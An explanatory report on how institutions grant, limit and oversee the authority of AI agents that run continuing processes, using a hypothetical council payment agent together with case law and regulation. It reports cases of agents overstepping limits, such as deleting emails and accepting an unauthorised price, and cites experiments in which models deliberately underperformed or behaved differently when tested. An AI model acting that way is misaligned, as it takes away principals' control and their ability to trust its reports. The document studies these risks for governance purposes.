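# Delegated authority for AI systems that run continuing processes: scope, stopping points and human intervention

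## What does it mean to give an AI system authority over a continuing process?

Delegated authority is the right to act on someone else's behalf. Institutions give it to employees, contractors and committees, and some now give a share of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools over several steps. (Lawyers call anyone who acts for another an "agent"; this report uses "agent in law" for that sense.) A chatbot that drafts a single letter needs hardly any authority, because a person reads the letter and decides whether to send it. But before an AI agent runs a workflow day after day, someone has to decide what it may do, when it must stop, which decisions go to a person and who answers for the result.

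A hypothetical city council uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. About 100 invoices arrive each working day, averaging $1,200. The agent matches each one to a purchase order (the council's record of what it agreed to buy), writes to the supplier if the two differ, and pays. It pays about $120,000 a day, or $30 million over a year of 250 working days. The council is the principal, the institution that authorizes the agent to act on its behalf.

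### Capability, permission, authority and autonomy

Capability is what the payment agent can do with its skills, tools and access. Technical permission is what the council's computer systems and its bank let the agent's account do. Authority is what the council has given the agent the right to do. Autonomy is how far the agent chooses its steps without a person's involvement.

Capability, permission, authority and autonomy can each change while the others stay the same. If an upgrade lets the agent read handwritten invoices that it used to garble, its capability grows. If a technician gives the agent's login the right to delete supplier records, but the agent has no tool that can issue the command, only its permission grows. If the council resolves that the agent must not pay a building firm the council is suing, the agent's authority shrinks, even though the software is unchanged and a payment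 to the firm would still go through. And if the finance office drops its rule that a clerk must confirm every payment, the agent is allowed to make the same payments as before but has more autonomy in making them.

Institutions most need to watch the gap between permission and authority, because software checks only permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token, the digital pass that opens another system, and still lack delegated authority for a particular request. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes some promotions. She loses nothing of value, yet the researchers count this as a breach, and they are right. If the council's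 agent paid a genuine bill that it had no authority to pay, the council would get what it paid for but would have lost the chance to decide whether to pay.

Authority also depends on where the system works. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse on its own but does not thereby have the right to run a care home at the same level of autonomy. *ARC* uses "permission" for what is here called authority, and terms vary elsewhere too. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, distinguishes autonomy from an agent's "action-space (or authority, capabilities)". Treating authority and capabilities as the same thing works well enough for an engineer who limits an agent by taking tools away, but it doesn't fit the case of the building firm, where the council withdrew the right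 and left the tool in place.

A designer chooses how much autonomy an AI system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which is operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the most autonomous level, observer. It treats the choice of level as separate from the agent's capability. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of medium autonomy and low authority. The vacuum cleaner chooses its own route, but little depends on that choice. Involving a person does not change what an action does. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility, the degree to which an action's effects can be undone, as a property of the action itself. For example, a bank transfer is equally hard to recall whether a clerk approved it or the agent sent it alone.

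### The parts of a grant

A grant is the recorded decision that gives an AI agent its authority. Institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of every individual act, and *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) applies this practice to AI. In its account, the agent acts within set limits, asks at the boundary, and abstains or passes the matter to a person outside them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of content for a grant: purposes, boundaries of authorisation, wider considerations that guide the agent where the rules run out, and triggers for handing a decision back. An institution also needs the grant to state who gives the authority, who receives it and when it ends.

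| Part | What it settles | The council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Whose authority the agent carries | The city council, through its finance committee |
| Purpose | What the delegation is for, including where detailed limits give no answer | To pay the council's genuine debts correctly and on time |
| Scope | The actions, resources, counterparties, amounts and conditions that the grant covers | Payments to approved suppliers against a matching purchase order, up to $5,000 an invoice and $150,000 a day |
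| Stopping points | The conditions at which the agent must cease or pause its work | Loss of the connection to the purchase-order records |
| Escalation rules | Which decisions the agent passes to a person, and to whom | A supplier's change of bank details goes to the senior payments clerk |
| Owner | Who keeps the grant up to date and answers for its operation | The head of finance |
| Term | When the authority begins and when it lapses | Six months, unless the committee renews it |

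Limited evidence suggests that the purpose line matters as well as the dollar limits. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) tested an agent that chose people to contact and was repeatedly pressured to broaden its selection. The agent contacted people outside its scope in 4 of 15 runs when its purpose was specified and in 13 of 15 when the purpose was vague. Fifteen runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large, and the model, data and pressure were the same in both conditions.

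### Why a process differs from a single decision

When a council votes on whether to buy a fire engine, it has the facts in front of it and everyone knows when the decision happens. In a payment process, decisions are made without all the facts laid out, and not everyone knows when they happen.

Small actions add up. An agent that overpays every invoice by 1% loses $12 on the average bill, too little for a clerk to chase, but $300,000 over the year. A contractor who splits a $20,000 job into five bills of $4,000 gets each of them under the $5,000 cap. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally defines this as a sequence in which every action passes its own check while the sequence as a whole violates the policy. The usual remedy is a cumulative limit, a cap on the total of many actions, such as the money the agent pays one supplier in a month. Some harms have no such total. Baum and colleagues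 imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal has a decent reason, but over the week the refusals fall mostly on students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The head of the group, who takes mentoring seriously, would have objected to the pattern, though not to any single refusal.

Circumstances can also change after authority is granted. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose owners tested it under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A market disruption can void those assumptions while the model, strategy and credentials stay the same. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale. If the council's agent queues a payment on Friday and the council suspends the supplier on Monday morning, a queue that runs at noon on Monday will make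 the payment without authority unless something checks again at the moment of payment.

The process also may not give any sign that a review is due. In a simulation reported in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), agents drifted away from their initial behaviour over runs of 1,000 steps in three scenarios. The check on individual actions never triggered in the 3,000 steps, while the paper's own measure of drift kept rising to the end. This shows that a per-action check can miss drift throughout a run, but it is little evidence of how often that happens, because the simulation's designers built the drift in.

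Finally, earlier steps shape later ones. If the agent records a wrong account number on Monday, every later invoice from that supplier inherits it. Approvals have a similar afterlife. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compares how agent products reuse the consents that users have given, and finds that ordinary, harmless use steadily enlarges the set of actions an agent can take without asking again, quickly where the product matches old approvals to new actions loosely and more slowly where it matches them finely. Limits can also fade. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for the case in which several agents begin with explicit limits that stop having any effect as the work passes between them. And trouble tends to start well before it shows. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*,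 traced 95 failed runs back to their origins: the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was another two-thirds of the run. (An AI model did the tracing, and the sample holds only failures.)

### The arithmetic of a thousand steps

Suppose that each step stays in scope with probability 0.999, and that the steps are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about any other. The chance that two steps both stay in scope is 0.999 × 0.999. For 1,000 steps it is

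0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

So the chance of no breach is about 37%. If each invoice counts as one step, the council completes 1,000 steps in ten working days. With a 0.99 chance of avoiding a breach at each step, the figure Wang and colleagues use, the chance of no breach falls below one half at 69 steps, before the end of the first day. A 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a breach requires a breach rate of about one in 9,500 steps.

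Real steps are not independent, and dependence can make a clean fortnight more or less likely. It doesn't change the average, so at this rate the council should still expect one breach per 1,000 steps. Suppose that once in 10,000 steps the agent misreads a new tax rule and makes ten bad payments in a row before anyone corrects it. The average is still one breach per 1,000 steps, but the chance of a clean fortnight rises to about 90%, and the bad fortnight contains ten breaches. If instead exactly one invoice in every thousand is of a kind the agent always mishandles, the average is the same but a clean fortnight is impossible.

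Experiments have found both helpful and harmful dependence between steps, though these experiments measured wrong steps rather than unauthorised ones. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of 20 linked software tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks gave a predicted pass rate of 41.4% for the chains, but 74.4% passed. The researchers attributed the difference partly to their grading, which did not re-examine every intermediate step, and partly to the tendency of models that handle the early tasks in a setting to handle the later ones too.

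In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers and found that the more errors the record held, the more new ones the model made. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. When errors cluster like this, a first error is more likely to be followed by others, but the same paper notes that a run with no errors is also more likely than it would be if the same average rate were spread evenly. An error rate that climbs with the length of the run makes an error-free run less likely. Sinha and colleagues saw this too, with accuracy at turn 100 below its starting value even when they supplied a flawless history. A rate that the council measures in a short trial may therefore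 be lower than the agent's rate over a longer run.

The formula also leaves out repair. Wang and colleagues give a model with made-up numbers, in which each step of a clean run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step of a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of catching and fixing the error, about six in ten survive. A payment outside the agent's scope is still a breach if the bank returns the money, but the council is much better off getting it back.

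For these reasons, 37% is a poor forecast for any particular agent. Ten days without a failure are also weak evidence of safety, because an agent whose failures come ten at a time will usually get through ten days without one.

### Delegation without constant watching

A clerk who rechecked every payment would be doing the agent's job. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The problem of controlling delegated work is much older than AI, and Baum and colleagues draw on three bodies of thought about it.

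Supervisory control comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed it for automated equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts that he and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea work. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. As automation grows, it becomes harder to monitor the machine without losing the benefit of automating, so more of the supervisor's work shifts to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. The theory assumes a physical system whose state can be clearly measured, such as a vehicle with an instrument that shows whether it is at the right depth. The council has no instrument that shows whether a payment was proper. That may depend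 on what a supplier delivered to a depot last month, and an auditor may be the first to find out.

In Peter Drucker's management by objectives, a manager sets goals and limits, leaves a human subordinate to do the work, and judges the results. This assumes that the subordinate is competent, learns what the organisation cares about through training, colleagues and conversation, and can answer when the manager asks whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues doubt that any of these channels works reliably with an AI agent; for example, correcting it in conversation may not change how it behaves next time. Shajari adds that career, reputation and professional duty hold an employee back from acts that the access system would allow, and that software has no direct equivalent. A council that copies a good clerk's job description into an AI agent's grant of authority therefore leaves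 out most of what made the clerk safe.

Principal-agent theory, from economics, starts from less trust because the delegate knows more than the principal about what is going on and has their own interests. The principal therefore specifies the authorised actions, demands reports and arranges the pay so that honest work is also profitable. The first two tools carry over to software, but pay incentives do not, since the payment agent has no salary or job to lose. Baum and colleagues accordingly replace divergent interests with misalignment, meaning dispositions that differ from what the principal intended, and with drift in behaviour. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise suggests that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but it cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or behaved differently when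 they detected an evaluation. If that is possible, the council cannot rely on the agent's reports alone and also needs records that the agent does not write.

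## What authority can an institution lawfully give to an automated system?

Most suppliers will never see the council's internal grant of authority. A supplier who holds a written promise from the payment agent cares only whether it binds the council. That is mostly a question of private law, which determines when one party's acts bind another. Public law matters more to someone who applies to the council for a benefit or a licence, because it limits which decisions an official may delegate to another person or an automated system.

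### Agents in law, and tools

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American common law of delegation. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow the Restatement although no legislature enacted it. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the principal agrees that the agent in law will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent in law agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent in law owes the principal loyalty and may not, for example, take a secret commission from a supplier.

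Actual authority is the authority that the principal has given. An agent in law has it if, when they act, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants the act done. A clerk whom the council has told to pay bills of up to $5,000 has actual authority to pay a $4,000 bill but not a $6,000 one. Because the test depends on reasonable belief, authority can lapse without anyone withdrawing it if circumstances change so much that the agent in law ought to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A clerk who reads that police have arrested a supplier's director for fraud should hold that supplier's payment, even if the standing instruction is to pay it.

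Apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that someone has authority to act for the principal. If the council takes away a clerk's power to place orders but leaves him at the purchasing desk, his next order may still bind the council, because apparent authority lasts until the third party's belief stops being reasonable. Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, so a stranger who merely announces that he buys for the council does not bind it.

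Software fits agency law badly. A program cannot agree to serve or owe loyalty, it has no money to pay damages, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to have a reasonable belief about its principal's wishes. The official commentary to the Restatement of Agency therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) calls "electronic agent", a term from an American uniform act on computer transactions, oxymoronic.

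Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, disagree with scholars who want the law to treat AI agents as legal agents. They point out that incentives and penalties are the wrong tools for software. They use agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to computer science for the means. One such means is the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another, since its owner decides which requests it will accept. They also find that computer science has no counterpart to the fiduciary duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build these duties into the training of AI agents. Computer scientists have begun to borrow from the law too. Zhang and colleagues start from the Restatement's definition when testing whether AI agents stay within their authority, but add that users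 mostly convey that authority in ordinary language, which is ambiguous.

Desai and Riedl's approach seems right, but treating the agent as a tool removes a source of compensation. When a human clerk exceeds his authority, he breaches a duty to the council, which can discipline or sue him, and the supplier can usually sue him for claiming authority he lacked. With software there is no clerk to sue, so the loss falls on the council or the supplier unless one of them has a claim against the company that sold the system.

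### When a promise outside the limit binds the council

Suppose the council ordered park benches for $4,800. The price of timber rises, and the joiner invoices $6,800. The payment agent detects the mismatch and writes to the joiner about it, as it should. But it then tells the joiner, from the council's address, that the council accepts the new price and will pay within 30 days. The joiner delivers the benches, relying on that message. The grant capped the agent at $5,000 per invoice and gave it no right to change an order.

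If the council were a private company, the joiner would have a good case. If a court reasoned by analogy with apparent authority, the joiner would point out that the buyer told suppliers to send invoice queries to this address, let the agent write in its name and paid earlier adjustments without protest. If the court treated the agent as a tool, the joiner would not need apparent authority, because the acceptance would be the buyer's own message. The court would ask only how a reasonable supplier would have understood it. Either way, the $5,000 cap would be no defence, because the joiner had no way of knowing about it. The buyer could prevent this cheaply by printing on every purchase order that automated messages cannot change a price.

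The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

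*Moffatt* supports attribution, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot can make a contract. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and caused the customer a loss through reasonable reliance on it. An institution that had tested its system carefully might defeat a claim of that kind, but the same care would not release it from a contract. The decision also carries little weight as a precedent. The passenger had no lawyer, and the airline relied on contract terms that it never put in evidence. In a message to other lawyers a few days later, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. The separate-entity argument would probably fail in a higher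 court too, since a program has neither legal personality nor assets.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) reached the same position on attribution in much more detail. It adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with an official guide the following year (UNCITRAL, 2025). A model law is a template and has no force until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract does not fail merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Identifying the user may mean looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the particular action, and cannot escape attribution merely because the outcome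 was unexpected.

The guide describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality. It separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an output, from that person's liability, which other law determines. It also leaves agency law in place because the user may be acting for someone else. If the council hired a contractor to run the payment agent, Article 7 might attribute the agent's outputs to the contractor, and agency law would determine whether the contractor's acts bound the council.

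Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user did not expect it. A joiner who receives an acceptance at $6,800 for benches ordered at $4,800, after a rise in timber prices, has no reason to suspect a malfunction, but an acceptance at $680,000 would give the joiner reason to suspect one. A council that has tested its agent well may also find the first condition harder to meet, since it can hardly call a failure unforeseeable if it has already recorded similar failures.

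Parties can settle these matters by contract instead. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers businesses standard terms drafted in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute has not yet approved the draft. For legislatures, Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a ready-made statute that would help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one.

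The joiner's case is weaker against a real council, because public bodies often have a protection that companies lack. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v Merrill* (1947), local representatives of a government insurer told two Idaho farmers that it would cover their reseeded wheat, although a federal regulation excluded it. Drought destroyed the crop, and the US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded their authority. Many American courts apply a similar rule to cities. But the government had published the regulation in *Merrill*, whereas the council's $5,000 cap is in an unpublished grant. How far the council could rely on the cap would depend on local law and on whether the cap had any basis in a statute or a published rule.

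### Powers that a statute gives to an official

Refusing a welfare claim or revoking a taxi licence, unlike paying a debt, requires a legal power, and the statute that creates the power usually names its holder. Courts presume that the named holder must exercise the power personally unless the statute, expressly or by implication, lets someone else do so. This presumption protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker and the citizen's claim to that decision-maker's judgement. The American Law Institute has a similar rule for private dealings, under which an agent's act does not count as the principal's if the law does not allow the principal to delegate it.

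The English case of *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953) shows how strictly the law can limit delegation. A statutory scheme gave a local board the power to discipline dockworkers, and the board left suspensions to its port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect, even though the manager was competent and worked for the board. English councils now have an express power to delegate under section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972, but only to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority, which excludes an AI agent. A council that wants an AI agent to handle licence applications has to delegate the power to an officer and be able to show that the officer, using the software, made the decision.

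Central government has more room to let officials make decisions for ministers, because of *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to requisition property, and a civil servant signed the notice that took over a food factory. The owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each in person, so a responsible official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to Parliament. Strictly speaking, the official is therefore not exercising delegated power.

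The case for extending *Carltona* to software is that the practical need is at least as great and the minister would still answer to Parliament. But Lord Greene assumed that the minister would choose an official senior enough for the work, who would think about the case. Software has no rank, and whether it thinks about a case in the relevant sense is disputed. The principle also does not apply where a statute requires the minister's personal attention. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s because the minister had not personally considered the order that detained him. A department that relied on *Carltona* alone for an automated decision would be taking a considerable risk.

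In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an officer of the Australian Taxation Office entered details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept about $839,000, including interest, if Mr Pintarich paid by a set date. He paid on time, but the office later demanded further interest and maintained that it had never decided to waive it. Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. No officer had reached the conclusion in the letter, so there was no decision for Mr Pintarich to enforce.

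Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the law could not keep requiring human mental processes when automation was becoming ordinary in government, and that it was unfair to let an agency disown a formal letter that the recipient had every reason to trust. His concern about fairness is hard to answer, since Air Canada had to compensate for its chatbot's mistake while a tax office could treat its own letter as if it had decided nothing. But the majority had a point, because an official who never considered whether to waive the interest has not exercised the power to waive it. The case concerned a letter that an officer had triggered by mistake, so it does not settle the status of a process that a department has deliberately automated in full, though it gives such a department good reason to ask for legislation.

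Several legislatures have authorised automated decisions through deeming provisions, which treat a computer's output as the official's decision. Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make certain decisions, and deems the minister to have made them. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does the same for the head of the department. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The Finance Act 2020 gave the UK tax authority a similar power for some routine notices, with retrospective effect, after taxpayers challenged notices that no identifiable officer had issued.

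A deeming provision treats an official as having made the computer's decision, but a citizen can still challenge that decision for breaking the rules of the scheme. Most of these provisions date from a time when government software applied fixed rules. Australia's Administrative Review Council advised in 2004 that automated systems should generally make decisions themselves, rather than help an official make them, only when the decisions involve no discretion. An AI agent that reads a claimant's letter and chooses its next inquiry may well count as a computer program under these statutes, but it does the kind of work that the Council wanted to keep for people.

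Reform has been slow. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on one in November 2024. Narrower amendments to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they make by computer program. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, included automated decisions by public bodies in the work programme it announced in September 2025. Until a general framework exists, a British or Australian agency has to check each power separately.

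### Rules that require a person

Even an institution with clear authority to automate may have to keep a person involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

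The article protects individuals, so it has little bearing on payments to companies. It could apply if the payment agent froze the account of a self-employed cleaner who depended on the council's money. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection authorities have advised that a token human gesture does not take a decision outside it, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. A clerk who confirms or releases every freeze without opening the file would not meet that standard.

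In December 2023, the European Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. In a long workflow, the legally important decision may therefore come several steps before the one an employee signs.

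The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The new articles generally permit significant decisions of this kind, which Article 22 prohibited apart from listed exceptions. Organisations must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the definition could change without a new Act.

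The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed and used. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for essential public benefits. An agent that only pays suppliers would not normally be high-risk. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The extent of oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

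Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to follow the developer's instructions and to monitor how the system operates. If the organisation has reason to think that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

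None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month.

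### Which step the person must control

Suppose the council adds a second agent to process hardship payments. It reads an application, finds the applicant's payroll records, estimates their income, works out what they are entitled to and drafts a letter. An officer reads the letter and approves it. If the agent has pulled the records of another person with the same name, the letter will still look correct and the officer will probably approve it. The council has a competent officer who can reject the result and a button that stops the system, but nobody checked that the records belonged to the applicant.

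The general rules on human involvement do not say at which step in such a sequence the officer should be involved. Article 22 and its UK successor focus on the decision but do not specify which of the agent's steps counts as the decision, although the SCHUFA ruling shows that it can be an early one. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to intervene but does not say when they must check the system's work. However, for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 generally bars any action on a match until two competent people have separately verified it. Financial regulators also require automatic halts in trading systems. These specific rules work because legislators can identify events such as a face match or a trading order in advance.

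Baum and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models of oversight behind Article 14, which were developed for systems with identifiable points for human intervention, whereas an AI agent produces a stream of small actions. In their view, a principal who sets the agent's rules beforehand and revises them after inspecting the results is still exercising oversight, arguably in line with Article 14.

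The article's wording gives them some support, since it ties the extent of oversight to the system's autonomy and context. But it also requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt the system while it is in use, so good rules would not be enough if nobody were on duty. A council that wants an officer to check the payroll match as well as the letter will have to write that into the grant of authority.

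## How can the permitted scope be written down?

A written scope is clear enough if two people who read it and know the facts about an invoice agree on whether the agent was allowed to pay it. "Pay our suppliers" fails this test because one reader would let the agent pay a deposit on undelivered goods and another would not. Similarly, Holmström (2026) writes in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* that "Help with customer support" is too broad, and that it would be better to tell the agent to draft replies to billing enquiries from approved help articles.

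### The payment agent's scope in full

The council's scope could look like this:

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To pay the council's genuine debts correctly and on time. The purpose can justify holding a payment but never exceeding a limit. |
| Permitted actions | Match invoices to purchase orders; write to a supplier to query a difference; pay a matched invoice; hold an invoice |
| Forbidden actions | Change a supplier's bank details; accept a new price or promise a payment; create or alter a purchase order |
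| Data and systems | Read the purchase orders, delivery records and supplier register. Write only to the payment queue and the invoice mailbox. |
| Counterparties | Suppliers on the council's register, except any that the council has suspended or is suing |
| Conditions at the moment of payment | The invoice matches an open purchase order on supplier, goods and price; the depot has recorded the delivery; the bank account is the one on the register; the council has not already paid the invoice |
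| Limit per payment | $5,000, including tax |
| Cumulative limits | $150,000 a day in total; $20,000 a month to any one supplier |
| Duration | Six months from the finance committee's approval |
| Sub-delegation | None |
| Anything not listed | Take no action and pass the case to the senior payments clerk |

The permitted actions need exact verbs. *Toward a Science of Intent* describes an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time, because the same words can stand for several different actions. An instruction to notify a customer may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking someone to approve it. If the council told its agent to "resolve" mismatched invoices, the agent could resolve the joiner's $6,800 bill by querying it, rejecting it or agreeing to it. The scope allows the agent to query the bill but not to agree to it.

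The council needs to list forbidden actions even though the last row already rules out everything the scope does not list, because an agent can stretch a permitted action to cover something close to it. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier, asks about a late payment and gives a new account number in the same email. An agent allowed to answer queries might update the register as part of its answer. The ban on creating purchase orders has a different purpose. An agent that could both raise orders and pay invoices could create an order to match any invoice. *Toward a Science of Intent* has a similar example, in which an institution lets a user draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both in one workflow.

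Holmström separates the right to read records from the right to change them. He also treats drafting a message, sending it, altering a record, approving an exception and committing money as separate decisions, even if one screen offers them all. He worries that the screen's design can give an agent more authority without anyone deciding to do so. If an agent drafts replies in a window where an employee can send them with one click, and managers reward speed, the employee may soon be sending whatever the agent writes.

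The conditions also specify which records count as proof. A supplier's email saying that the goods have arrived does not count, so the agent has to wait for the depot's record. The conditions must hold when the agent pays, so it may not pay a supplier whom the council suspended while the invoice was in the queue.

For the last few rows, the council can follow IMDA's recommendation that an agent's authority should generally be limited in time and non-transferable, with a defined way to request more. IMDA also recommends that people not give an agent wider permissions than their own, so a clerk who is allowed to approve bills of up to $2,000 could not set the agent's limit at $5,000.

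### What the cumulative limits catch

Suppose a sham company gets onto the supplier register. An accomplice in the parks department raises 30 purchase orders of $4,900 each and records 30 deliveries that never happened, and one morning 30 matching invoices arrive. Each is below the $5,000 limit. Together they come to

30 × $4,900 = $147,000,

which is below the daily limit of $150,000. With only those two limits, the agent would pay all 30 and have $3,000 left that day for every other supplier. The monthly supplier limit is the only one that these payments break. Four of them come to $19,600, and a fifth would bring the total to $24,500, so the agent has to stop after four. The council loses $19,600 instead of $147,000.

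The supplier limit works only if the council defines its terms carefully. If "a month" means a calendar month, the sham company can collect $19,600 on 31 March and another $19,600 on 1 April. A rolling period of 30 days prevents this. If "supplier" means a name on the register, a firm that registers under two names gets two allowances, so the council should count by tax number or bank account. The contractor who splits a $20,000 job into five bills of $4,000 would still stay within the limit, because the bills total exactly $20,000. To catch him, the council would have to add up all the bills for each job.

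A tight limit also creates work. The agent pays about $2.5 million a month, which at $20,000 per supplier would have to be spread across at least 125 suppliers. In practice, a few large suppliers would exceed the limit. If a waste contractor sends 15 bills of $4,000 a month, the agent can pay five and a clerk has to deal with the other ten. The council could give the contractor a higher limit, but someone would then have to keep a list of exceptions, and a fraudster would benefit from getting onto it.

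### Delegation envelopes

*Toward a Science of Intent* gives a mathematical version of a written scope. It sorts the terms into four kinds of condition. Semantic conditions define the task. Evidentiary conditions determine which records the agent may rely on and how recent they must be. Procedural conditions cover the method, including the permitted tools and checks, and institutional conditions cover roles, limits and approvals. The delegation envelope is the set of actions that satisfy all four:

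D = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

A is the set of actions available to the agent. The symbols σ, ε, π and ι stand for the semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions, and ∧ means "and".

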